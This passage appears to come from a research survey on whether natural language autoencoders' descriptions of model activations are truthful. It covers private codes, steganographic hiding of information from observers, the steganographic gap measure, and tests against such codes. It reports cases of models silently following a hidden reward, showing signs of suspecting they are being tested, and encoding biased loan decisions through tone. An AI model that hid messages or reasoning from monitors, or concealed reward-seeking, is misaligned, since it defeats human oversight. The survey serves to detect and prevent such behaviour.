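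Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide good evidence that the writer does more than guess at the text the model is reading. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. They then used the writers that Anthropic had released for the original models, without further training, to describe the copies' internal states. The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

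Some of these positions were in prompts that were identical for all three copies of a model and contained none of the words. In those prompts, the descriptions named the right word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Because the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

Descriptions can also make information easier to use. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge when a book was written, what an essayist's native language was and how old a blogger was. With almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, which leaves less room for descriptions to improve its accuracy.

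But better reconstruction did not always make the descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing followed several tests through 12 training runs, and scores on all of them rose sharply in the first 100 iterations. After that they diverged:

| What the descriptions had to reveal | Trend after iteration 100 |
|---|---|
| A concealed word | Mostly kept improving |
| A concept that researchers had added to the activations | Mostly kept improving |
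| The age of a blogger | Flat |
| Whether a hint had caused a wrong answer | Flat |
| The method the model used on a mathematics problem | Declined |
| The historical period of a book | Declined |

The reconstruction reward kept improving throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the writer may drop information that would help an auditor in favor of information that does more to rebuild the activation.

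### Training that starts from false descriptions

If the initial summaries keep the descriptions readable, they might also determine whether the descriptions are true. Zhang and Turner (2026), cited in Denamganaï's *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), tested this by using Anthropic's code to train two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's normal guesses about what the model was thinking. For the other, they told Claude to write false statements related to the text. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on a Latin American textile craft, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

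After training, Zhang and Turner had Claude Opus 4.8 check the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts. They called a claim plausible if it was true of the text the model had been reading.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after initial fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after initial fine-tuning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

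The two autoencoders ended with almost the same FVE, but the one with the normal start made about eleven times as many plausible claims. Even with that start, reinforcement learning made the descriptions less plausible as it improved reconstruction.

Training does remove some kinds of useless text. In another run, Zhang and Turner ended every initial summary with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The writer learned to repeat the sentence, but it disappeared within 100 iterations of reinforcement learning. Because it was the same in every description, it gave the reader no information and used up some of the limited space. A false statement that changes with the text can still help the reader.

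Zhang and Turner propose two explanations for the high FVE of the false descriptions. One is that a few true fragments account for most of it. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to write falsehoods. Earlier work had found that the final paragraph of a description, which covers the last token, matters far more to reconstruction than the rest. An autoencoder they trained on only the final paragraphs of Claude's normal summaries reached an FVE of 0.67.

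The other explanation is that the falsehoods follow a pattern. If Claude tended to write about dogs whenever the text was a recipe, the reader could learn that a mention of dogs indicates a recipe. Denamganaï proves that a reconstruction score alone cannot rule out such a code. The two explanations could both be true, but these experiments directly support only the first.

The experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's configuration. Its normal autoencoder's descriptions were also far less truthful than those from Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, for which Zhang and Turner report truth rates of 64% for claims about themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Anthropic's autoencoder may therefore be less sensitive to a bad start, although nobody appears to have tested this. It had the lower reconstruction score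 of the two, with an FVE of only 0.61, even though its descriptions were more truthful.

### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much reconstruction depends on individual claims, using the writer and reader released for Qwen2.5-7B. The quality of a reconstruction is

r(z) = (cos(R(z), h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and the floor is its average when the reconstruction and the activation come from different texts. A score of 0 is therefore chance and 1 is perfect. Let z′ be the description with claim c changed to a contrary one and everything else left alone. The claim counts as grounded if

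r(z) − r(z′) > τ

for some threshold τ. Suppose the floor is 0.50 and the original description gives a cosine of 0.92, so that r is 0.84. If naming a different Korean king lowers the cosine to 0.91, r falls to 0.82. The drop of 0.02 is below a threshold of 0.05, so the king's name is not grounded.

The released model's descriptions allowed its internal state to be reconstructed well, with an average r of 0.84. But of 1,517 specific claims, only 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. Changing nearly any single detail had very little effect on the reconstruction.

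Dingeto treats the figure of about 2% as a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a related control, reconstruction succeeded only 28% of the time in picking out a topic that the activation was known to contain. If the audit missed grounded claims at a similar rate, the true share would still be below a tenth. Repetition could also hide a claim's importance, since a description that mentions a rabbit six times may reconstruct the activation just as well after one mention is changed to a mouse.

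The activation may lack most of the details. Dingeto trained probes, simple models that read information from activations. After correction for guessing, the probes recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy and the general subject with 18%. A writer trained on detailed summaries may therefore add details that the activation doesn't contain.

A grounded claim can also be false, since the test shows only that the reader relies on the wording. In experiments with artificial data, Dingeto found that reconstruction could depend heavily on false wording. Rewarding the writer for grounded claims did not help with the released model either. The training measure improved, but the separate audit found no more grounded claims than before. The writer had mostly merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed what the measure counted.

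### Finding the true account in a line-up

Dingeto's audit concerns the reader that trained with the writer. Denamganaï tested what other readers could learn from the descriptions, using 96 real chatbot conversations. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short, true account of one aspect, such as the topic or what the user had asked for. The model then wrote as many as eight altered versions, each with one or two claims changed. For example, it might turn a question about trademarks into one about copyright.

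Qwen2.5-7B processed each conversation, and its released autoencoder described the activation two tokens from the end. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a language model not used in training the autoencoder, then read the description and chose an account from the line-up. The score (AUC) is the fraction of rival accounts that the true one beats, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

A line-up can reveal its answer without the description, for instance if all the rivals share a change that the true account lacks. Denamganaï therefore repeated every test with a description from a different conversation and used that score as the baseline for a normalized gain. DeepSeek scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one, so its gain was (0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563), or 12%.

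In an easier version of the task, the wrong options were true accounts of other conversations, so the reader only had to identify the right conversation. The table gives the AUC for this version and the normalized gain for telling the true account from close false ones. In the last column, the true account is reworded so that a reader cannot succeed by recognizing its original phrases.

| Reader and evidence | Right conversation, AUC | True account, gain | Reworded true account, gain |
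|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek with the transcript | 0.970 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek with the description | 0.857 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Co-trained reader with the description | 0.786 | 17.8% | 2.0% |

The descriptions were usually enough to identify the conversation, but they did little to separate true accounts from close false ones. DeepSeek's gain was small but statistically significant with either wording. The co-trained reader, which compared the activations it produced from the description with those it produced from each account, lost nearly all its gain when the wording changed. With Gemma-3-12B, another open model, DeepSeek's gain from the descriptions was about 25%.

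Denamganaï attributes the gap to the training objective, which never compares a true account with a false one. The LineupRL experiments on time series support this explanation, since captions became more exact when the writer trained against close distractors. An autoencoder trains without distractors, so a detail earns reward only to the extent that it improves the reconstruction.

The test is demanding, however. It requires the description of a single token to settle details of a whole conversation, whereas auditors look for themes that recur across many tokens. Some of the details may also be missing from the activation. A probe that read the activation directly had a gain of only 17.3% with the original wording and 4.9% with the new wording. The transcript's near-perfect result is also partly due to the test's design, because Denamganaï kept only rivals that a model with the transcript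 had rejected.

People can read a transcript without an autoencoder, so Denamganaï also tested a fact about the model's processing, namely whether a hint changed its answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with hints in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion. Suppose it answers B without a hint. If it answers D when the professor suggests D, the hint changed its answer. If it answers B when the professor suggests B, the hint made no difference. In both cases the transcript shows a hint followed by the same letter, so only the run without a hint shows whether the hint changed the answer.

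A probe could distinguish the two cases from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. No reader that used them had a gain above 8%. Bazzani and Mossing had a similar problem with Qwen3-8B, where changing the training method did not make the descriptions better at revealing the influence of hints. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. Denamganaï's probe shows that at least some of this information can be in the activation but missing from the description.

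### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue on philosophical grounds that reconstruction permits these failures because a description can identify an internal state, by giving enough information to pick it out, without explaining what the state does. In their example, a description identifies a state as one that "fires on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'" and explains it as the model deciding to soften bad news.

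If the reader can rebuild the activation from the first part alone, deleting the second part would not change the score. Replacing the second part with a false explanation, such as that the model is estimating the user's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the explanation is true. To test the explanation, researchers would have to alter the state and see whether the model stopped softening bad news.

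Šekrst and Geld interpret Anthropic's deletion experiment the same way. False claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the right activation. The experiment also did not test explanations of what the model was doing, because all the deleted claims were about the text.

Anthropic replies that it does not rely on reconstruction alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked their case studies' conclusions by other means, including experiments that altered the model's activations. In the description for the couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and changed related words to match. They then used the reader to produce activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and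 about half the time it used "mouse" or "house" instead.

In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change to its activation. Because the edit did not contain the answer, this is better evidence that the description had captured something behind the choice. However, the model's original behaviour was fragile and did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

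Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments connect the state to the model's behaviour. They argue that the state could still be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, since changing any of these could have the same effect.

The disagreement matters most for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found such signs in the descriptions for 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified and 16% of runs in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, but for less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Claude did not voice any suspicion in the destructive-behaviour test. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in each one. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to these changes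 in the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

The language-switching case is Anthropic's best answer. A description of how the model represented the user led researchers to a specific prediction about the training data, which they confirmed without using the autoencoder's reader. But it is one of few published cases, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report how often such leads turn out to be wrong. The problem also left evidence in the training data. Šekrst and Geld point out that a production model with a hidden goal may leave no comparable evidence, so auditors may be unable to run this independent check in the cases where they most need it.

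They recommend reporting the identifying and explanatory parts of a description separately, and labelling each explanation a hypothesis until someone has tested it by intervening on the model. The reader could make these tests easier: researchers would edit one explanatory clause, apply the resulting change to the model's activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the clause predicts.

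## Private codes and hidden messages

When a writer and a reader train together, as they do in a natural language autoencoder, they can start to use words in ways nobody else does. The reader's success may then be weak evidence of how much anyone else could learn from the text. But outsiders can find a text hard to use for several reasons, some more worrying than others.

Dense shorthand leaves out what its reader can fill in. A nurse who writes "72F c/o SOB x3d" means that a 72-year-old woman has complained of shortness of breath for three days. Most people can't read the note, but anyone can look up the abbreviations.

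An accidental private code is a convention that a writer and reader fall into because it raises their score. Suppose a summarizer trains with its reader and happens to write "a productive meeting" slightly more often when the team has gone over budget. The reader picks up the pattern and gets a few more budget questions right, which rewards the writer for using the phrase more consistently. Eventually the phrase means "over budget" to this reader.

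Steganography hides a message inside a text that appears to say something else. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a classic scenario from 1984, in which two prisoners plan an escape while a warden reads all their letters. They might agree beforehand that "my cousin sends her love" means "tonight", so that the warden sees only an ordinary letter. If they encrypted the message instead, the warden couldn't read it but would see that they were hiding something.

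An accidental code differs from steganography only in intent, which may not be clear from the text. Anwar and colleagues give the odd wording in o3's reasoning as an unclear case, since it could be harmless or an attempt to encode something. Steganographic text can also look normal. The classical detection method compares a text with a large sample of texts that have no hidden messages, but this is circular for reasoning traces, because collecting the sample requires already knowing which traces hide something.

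### Why success does not fix a public meaning

The philosopher David Lewis analysed the simplest version of the problem in *Convention* (1969), using what are now called signalling games. One player sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and the other sees only the signal and acts. Both win if the action suits the state. In Lewis's best-known example, a church sexton sees whether the British army is coming by land or by sea and hangs one or two lanterns, and Paul Revere gives the matching warning.

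One lantern for land and two for sea works perfectly, and so does the reverse, as long as both men use the same code. With ten states and ten signals, 10! or 3,628,800 different conventions always succeed. An outsider who knows only that the players never fail can't tell which convention they use, and one picked at random would give the right meaning for only one signal in ten on average. As Denamganaï summarizes Lewis's point, a signal's meaning is just the convention that the pair settles into.

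Researchers in emergent communication have AI agents play such games and study the languages they develop. The task determines what these languages can express. If the listener only has to find one object at a time, the speaker can use a single symbol for a blue circle and never needs a word for "blue". Denamganaï cites experiments by Mu and Goodman in which agents that had to refer to sets of objects developed more systematic languages.

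Models that start with a human language can still drift away from it during training, which researchers call language drift. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Facebook researchers trained two models to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. When reinforcement learning updated both models, their language diverged from human language, so the researchers kept one of them fixed. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, had one model translate French into English and a second translate that English into German. When the reward depended only on the German, the first model's output drifted away from ordinary English.

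Dingeto traces hidden information in reconstruction training back to an image system described in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017). One network turned aerial photographs into street maps, a second turned the maps back into photographs, and training rewarded them for recovering the original. Street maps leave out details such as the fittings on a roof, yet these reappeared in the recovered photographs. Without anyone intending it, the first network had learned to store the details in the map as a pattern too faint for people to notice, and the second had learned to decode it.

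### The relabelling argument

Denamganaï's proof that reconstruction cannot rule out a private code applies Lewis's point to autoencoders. As before, the writer W turns an activation h into a description, and the reader R turns the description into an estimate of h. The argument has five steps:

1. A reconstruction score depends only on how R(W(h)) compares with h. The words in between do not count.
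2. Let σ be a rule that replaces each text with another and never gives two texts the same replacement, so that it can always be undone. Swapping "red" and "blue" everywhere is one such rule.
3. Build a new writer that produces the old description and then makes the swap, W′(h) = σ(W(h)). Build a new reader that undoes the swap and then reads as before, R′(z) = R(σ⁻¹(z)).
4. The new pair's estimate is R′(W′(h)) = R(σ⁻¹(σ(W(h)))) = R(W(h)). Every estimate is the same as before, and so is every reconstruction score.
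5. A person who reads the new description does not undo the swap. If the old one said that the user had asked about a red car, the new one says blue, and the person believes it.

Suppose the old descriptions named the right one of the two colours 90% of the time. A person who trusts the new descriptions will be right 10% of the time, although the reconstruction score hasn't changed. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore can't guarantee that a person will learn the truth from a description, because the writer may not use words the way the person does.

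The proof assumes that the reader changes along with the writer. This is reasonable for an autoencoder, because both models are being trained. It is also reasonable for an agent that learns both to write and to read its notes, since it could relabel them and still complete as many tasks.

The conclusion is weaker when the reader is a fixed outside reader, F. If F takes "red" to mean red, it will not undo the swap, so F(σ(W(h))) will usually differ from F(W(h)). The score will then fall, and training will push the writer back towards the ordinary use of the word.

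But keeping the reader model fixed only pushes the writer to use words as that model does. The writer can still misstate details that the reader ignores, or use wording that models understand but people do not.

The proof also shows what is possible, not what is likely. Denamganaï notes that among the autoencoders that training produces, better reconstruction could still go with more useful descriptions. In practice, the writer starts from readable English and is penalized for drifting from it. Swapping two common words would incur that penalty, so it would worsen the full training objective even though the reconstruction score would stay the same. Swapping two rare words would incur a much smaller penalty.

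### Rewarding a reporter for being useful to another AI

In the relabelling argument, plain English and a code get the same score. Training can even favour the code, because a code can carry more information than true statements do. Alignment researchers discussed this possibility several years before natural language autoencoders appeared.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) is about how to train an AI to tell people what it knows. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what a security camera will show, and another part, the reporter, answers people's questions. Training might produce a direct translator, which is a reporter that says what the predictor knows, or a human simulator, which says what a person would believe after watching the video.

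If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show it still in place, the direct translator reports that it is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. People can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they know, and both kinds of reporter give the same answers to those. The training method must therefore favor the direct translator in some other way.

The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that published the report, offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results* (2022), several entrants suggested rewarding the reporter based on how well its answers helped a second AI do a task. In the most common version, the task was to guess the predictor's activations, which is very close to how a natural language autoencoder is trained. The entrants hoped that true answers would help the second AI more than answers about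 what a person would believe.

The center calls its first counterexample simple steganography. A reporter could send the second model a lot of information by "varying the phrasing and syntax of an answer without changing its meaning". It could also encode information in arbitrary answers to questions that people are unsure about.

Arbitrary answers can carry more information than true ones. Suppose there are 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions that people cannot check, and the true answer to each is "yes" one time in ten. Each true answer then carries about 0.47 bits of information, for a total of 47 bits. If the reporter ignores the questions and uses each "yes" or "no" as an arbitrary symbol, it can send 1 bit per answer, for a total of 100 bits. The second model can learn this code because it trains on the reporter's answers. True answers would carry as much information only if "yes" and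 "no" were equally likely.

Some people proposed preventing this by limiting answers to a few options and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. The center replied with a harder counterexample, in which the reporter describes a consistent world that fits everything people can observe but is chosen to suit the reporter's message. It might make up facts about the dark side of the moon. People could leave out irrelevant questions like that, but when someone may have tampered with the camera, the video also leaves many relevant questions open, including whether any tampering took place.

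The center was less confident in this second counterexample, which it called an additional pessimistic assumption because choosing a suitable world might take too much computation. It gave prizes to proposals that only this counterexample could defeat. Proposals that simple steganography could defeat received at most an honorable mention. Both counterexamples are theoretical worst cases, so they don't show how often training would produce such a code.

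### Codes in synthetic stories

Dingeto found codes of this kind in small experiments where the training was not designed to produce them. A program wrote short stories by filling five slots in a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto trained a small language model on 120,000 of these stories and recorded its activation in each one after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending. Dingeto then trained a writer and a reader together, the writer to describe each activation and the reader to reconstruct it from the description.

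Dingeto knew which details were true because a program had filled the slots. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The writer's description got only her name right, yet its reconstruction quality was 0.94, where 1 is perfect. The last column shows how much that quality fell when Dingeto changed one detail of the description.

| Slot | Story | Description | Fall in quality |
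|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reader depended on three false details and hardly at all on the true one. "Paint" mattered most, but it could not have been a report of the activity, because the model had not yet reached the activity when Dingeto recorded the activation. The word must have given the reader other information about the activation, much as the reporter in the prize counterexample uses an arbitrary answer as a symbol.

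Codes appeared in all five standard training runs, three with these stories and two with stories about a marketplace. Dingeto identified them by comparing how often the reader depended on a slot with how often the slot's content was true. If changing the place harmed reconstruction in 80% of descriptions but the place was right in only 20%, the difference would be 0.60. The differences for coded slots ranged from 0.30 to 0.80. The codes developed even though the writer had first learned from accurate descriptions.

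Dingeto then replaced the reader with an independent one that had never seen this writer's descriptions. Reconstruction depended on the coded wording in 53% to 89% of cases with the original reader, but in only 8% to 23% with the independent one. The independent reader still relied on the true details, whereas a generally worse reader should have made less use of those too. The result was nearly the same when the independent reader had learned from sentences with different phrasing and word order. These results are strong evidence that the false words carried information through a convention private to the original writer and reader.

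The main weakness is the artificial setting. The descriptions had a fixed form and drew on a few dozen words, so the writer had few ways to convey anything else about the activation. Dingeto saw a similar pattern in Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. Reconstruction depended on 48% of the words that its descriptions listed as coming from the text, but only 6% of those words appeared in it.

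The autoencoder released for Qwen2.5-7B looks different. Its reconstruction quality was 0.84 with the original descriptions and 0.75 after another model paraphrased them, but only 0.04 after Dingeto masked the content words. Paraphrasing would have broken a code that relied on exact wording, but one that relied on meaning might have survived, because a paraphrase would repeat the same false statements in other words.

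### The steganographic gap

Outside such experiments, researchers often cannot check every statement in a text. Anwar and colleagues instead compare how much the text helps two readers. One is the intended reader, which may know a code. The other is an observer, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. The steganographic gap is

Δ = G_intended − G_observer

where each G is the most that kind of reader can gain from the text on a chosen task. Dividing by the intended reader's gain gives the normalized gap:

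Δ / G_intended = 1 − G_observer / G_intended

Suppose both readers answer half the questions correctly without the text. With it, the intended reader gets 90% right and the observer 60%. Their gains are 0.4 and 0.1, so the gap is 0.3. The normalized gap is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, which means the observer misses three quarters of the benefit the intended reader gets from the text.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on puzzles that require tracking a coin through a series of flips. They trained one model to reason in plain language and two others to replace "heads" and "tails" with code words. Each model acted as the intended reader of its own traces, and another model served as the observer.

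| Intended reader's code words | Code words the observer uses | Intended reader's gain | Observer's gain | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Moon, East, West | none | 0.52 | about 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Sun, Moon, East, West | Sun, Moon | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Sun, Moon | none | 0.50 | about 0.15 | 0.70 |

The gap was close to zero when the two readers were the same model, as it should be. The observer lacks two code words in each of the last two rows, but the gaps are very different, so counting unfamiliar words is a poor substitute for measuring what the observer can do with the text.

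A gap can also come from a difference in skill. An ordinary mathematical argument that skips several steps could produce gains of 0.4 and 0.1 if the intended reader can fill in the steps and the observer can't. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that the gap doesn't show whether someone hid the information or the observer was too weak to use it. They recommend testing several observers of different abilities. If even very capable observers gain little, a code becomes a more likely explanation.

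A gap that closes with more capable observers is harder to interpret, because those observers may have worked out the code. When Anwar and colleagues gave observers more time to reason about the coin puzzles, the observers identified the code words more often and the gap shrank.

Differences in skill can also hide the gap that a code creates. A text might raise a weak observer's score from 40% to 80% and the intended reader's from 80% to 90%. The gap would be −0.3, even if a few points of the intended reader's gain came from a code. Anwar and colleagues found negative gaps when a weak observer read plain or lightly enciphered traces, because it had more to gain from them.

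The choice of observer also mattered in an experiment where the intended reader was a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write in a cipher. The gap was smaller when the observer was based on GPT-4.1 than when it was based on the newer GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family may be able to decode some of each other's text, or that the newer models' stricter safeguards may have hindered them. Testing only with an observer from the writer's model family could therefore miss a code that other models could not read.

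A text can convey information it doesn't state even when the gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications and then decide them from the summary alone. In the training data, the decision depended entirely on whether the applicant was English or Welsh. The model learned to write negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones without mentioning nationality. The original model, without this training, could predict the decisions from these summaries just as accurately, at about 88%, so there was no positive gap.

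By the measure's definition, these summaries are not steganographic, because any capable model can pick up on their tone. But a person reading them might mistake the tone for a fair judgement of the applicant's finances. Anwar and colleagues also report that in an earlier study of the same task, a model began with a public code based on tone and moved to a private one after much more training. So a model that shows no private code in an early test can still develop one later.

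### Changing readers on released models

Denamganaï tested two released autoencoders, one for Qwen2.5-7B and one for Gemma-3-12B, for private conventions by giving each reader the other writer's descriptions. The task was the line-up described earlier, in which a reader picks a true account of a conversation from similar false ones. If a writer and its own reader share a private convention, that reader should gain more from the writer's descriptions than the other reader does.

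The table shows the difference in normalized gain between each writer's own reader and the outside reader, in percentage points. A positive number means the writer's own reader did better.

| Writer | True account in its original wording | True account reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −0.3 | −5.3 |
| Gemma | +12.2 | −18.0 |

Neither difference for Qwen is statistically significant, so there is no sign that its writer and reader share a useful private convention. Gemma's reader was slightly better than Qwen's own at identifying which conversation a Qwen description was about, and clearly better when the descriptions were reworded.

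Both differences for Gemma are significant. Denamganaï takes the 12.2-point advantage as evidence that Gemma's writer and reader share conventions that an outsider misses. Greater skill in Gemma's reader probably does not explain the whole advantage, because it was only 0.3 points ahead of Qwen's reader on Qwen's descriptions. With reworded accounts, however, Gemma's reader did worse with the right description than with one from another conversation, and Denamganaï has no explanation for this reversal. The evidence for a private convention therefore comes from one model and one form of the test.

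Denamganaï also cites a study by Anurin that changed readers and measured reconstruction instead. Another model's reader could still use descriptions written for the first model, but quality fell by about 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Some of that gain may have come from the writer adapting to its own reader, though the loss could also partly reflect differences between the two readers, as with any steganographic gap.

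These descriptions were little help in telling true accounts from false ones, even to the writer's own reader, which could use any private convention the two shared. Private conventions therefore do not explain the poor results.

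## Tests and training choices that keep a text readable

A high downstream score can come from true statements, false ones, a private code or the reader's own knowledge. To find out which, researchers can repeat the task with one thing changed and see how far the score falls. Developers can try to prevent codes and false statements by changing how they train the writer, the reader or the model that the text describes.

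### A sequence of tests

The tests below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Models can do all the work except in the last one.

| Test | What changes | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty text | The reader gets a blank in place of the text | Answers the reader could give anyway | False or coded text that raises the score |
| Another item's text | The reader gets a text about a similar source | General hints that fit many sources | Codes that carry facts about this source |
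| Outside reader | A reader that had no part in training does the task | Codes private to the writer and its own reader | Conventions that models share and people lack |
| Paraphrase | Another model rewords the text | Codes in exact wording | False content, and codes in the choice of what to say |
| Masked content words | Blanks replace names, numbers, nouns and verbs | Codes in small words or layout, which survive masking | Whether the content words are true |
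| One claim reversed | One statement changes and the rest stay the same | Claims the reader ignores, and false ones it relies on | Claims that the text repeats elsewhere |
| A person | Someone does the same task with the same text | Text that only models can use | False statements that no question touches |

If a text can simply state the answer, as many explanations do, researchers also need to adjust for leakage.

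### One summary through every test

Suppose a writer and a reader have trained together on meeting summaries, and the writer produces this one: "Productive meeting on Tuesday. The team moved the launch to July 9, whilst Dana objected to the new supplier. Agreed 40k pkg." The launch is actually on June 9.

Each reader answers 20 questions about the meeting and would get 8 right without a summary. The counts here are assumed to be exact, but a real test would need many summaries because a difference of one or two answers could easily be due to chance.

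| Text | Reader | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Co-trained | 17 |
| Empty text | Co-trained | 8 |
| Summary of the team's previous meeting | Co-trained | 10 |
| Original summary | Outside model | 11 |
| Paraphrase | Co-trained | 16 |
| Content words masked | Co-trained | 9 |
| "July" changed to "August" | Co-trained | 15 |
| "Productive" changed to "difficult" | Co-trained | 15 |
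| Original summary | Colleague who missed the meeting | 10 |

The co-trained reader answers nine more questions correctly with the summary than without it. It could also answer two of those nine from the previous meeting's summary, because the team always meets on Tuesdays and Dana always attends. The other seven depend on this summary.

After paraphrasing, the reader keeps eight of its nine extra answers, which looks reassuring. The one it loses is the length of the supplier's contract, which the writer had signalled by choosing "whilst" over "while". This is also the only extra answer the reader keeps after masking.

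But the outside model answers only three more questions correctly with the summary than without it. It gets four more right using facts from the summary, but it takes the launch date literally and misses a question it had guessed correctly before.

Changing one claim at a time explains most of the difference. The co-trained reader has learned that this writer gives months one month late, so it reads July as June. When July is changed to August, the reader gets two more questions wrong. When "productive" is changed to "difficult", it gets two more questions wrong about whether the team is over budget. A fact-check would find the false date but not the coded use of "productive", because the meeting may have been productive.

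The colleague does slightly worse than the outside model because it read "40k pkg" as 40,000 packages instead of a packaging budget of $40,000. The writer's developers should get the writer to state the real date, say outright that the team is over budget, and write out the packaging budget. With only the paraphrase test, they would have found almost nothing to fix.

### Empty and mismatched texts

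Zhang and colleagues used both of these controls when they forecast time series from LineupRL's captions. They retrained the forecaster once with empty captions and once with captions from other series. The table shows the forecasts' mean squared error, so lower is better. ETTh2 and ETTm2 are measurements from electricity transformers.

| Basis of the forecast | ETTh2 | ETTm2 | River flow | Electricity demand |
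|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty captions | 0.845 | 0.800 | 1.060 | 0.913 |
| Other series' captions | 0.844 | 0.804 | 1.062 | 0.912 |
| Untrained captioner | 0.306 | 0.101 | 0.942 | 0.575 |
| LineupRL | 0.181 | 0.054 | 0.818 | 0.204 |
| Last value repeated, no caption | 0.305 | 0.060 | 1.296 | 0.908 |

LineupRL's captions clearly contain information about their own series. The last row shows why an empty text is sometimes too weak a baseline. On ETTh2, the untrained captions cut the error by almost two thirds compared with empty ones, yet the forecasts were no better than repeating the series' last value. On ETTm2 they were worse than that simple rule, and even LineupRL beat it only narrowly. A caption could do fairly well on these two datasets by stating only the final value.

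Empty and mismatched captions gave nearly the same error because the forecaster was retrained each time and could learn to ignore useless text. A reader that has not been retrained may believe the wrong text and do worse than with none. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, separate the two effects. Let p(y | z) be the probability that a reader gives the correct answer y after reading the right text z, p(y | z′) its probability after reading a closely related item's text, and p(y | ∅) its probability with no text. Then

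log [p(y | z) / p(y | z′)] = log [p(y | z) / p(y | ∅)] + log [p(y | ∅) / p(y | z′)]

The left side is the separation between the right text and the wrong one. On the right side, the first term is the benefit of the right text and the second is the harm done by the wrong one.

In their example, one source says that Alice lent Bob a book and the other says that Bob lent Alice a book. Suppose a reader is asked who lent the book, and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 with the right text, 0.5 with no text and 0.1 with the wrong text. The separation is 2.20 nats (units of the natural logarithm), but only 0.59 nats of that is the benefit of the right text over having no text. If both texts said only that someone lent a book, the separation would be zero.

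Lek and colleagues applied this measure to natural language autoencoders. Within a few hundred training updates, the separation rose from 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4 nats, so the descriptions were conveying more about their particular sources, not just the general topic. Unsupported claims and writing defects also increased during this training.

The mismatched text has to come from a source with different answers. Dingeto built such a control by shifting a dataset by one row and got a score of 0.163, well above chance, because neighbouring rows often came from the same document and shared the same facts. Shifting by half the dataset brought the score down to chance.

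### Rewording and masking

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their autoencoders' descriptions by rewriting them and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French did little damage, and the damage did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or cutting the description to two or three sentences did much more damage. Both of these rewrites remove information that anyone can read, so the larger losses are weak evidence of a code.

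Besides the paraphrasing and masking described earlier, Dingeto tried other changes on the autoencoder released for Qwen2.5-7B. Quality runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

| Change to the description | Reconstruction quality | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Function words masked | 0.72 | 85% |
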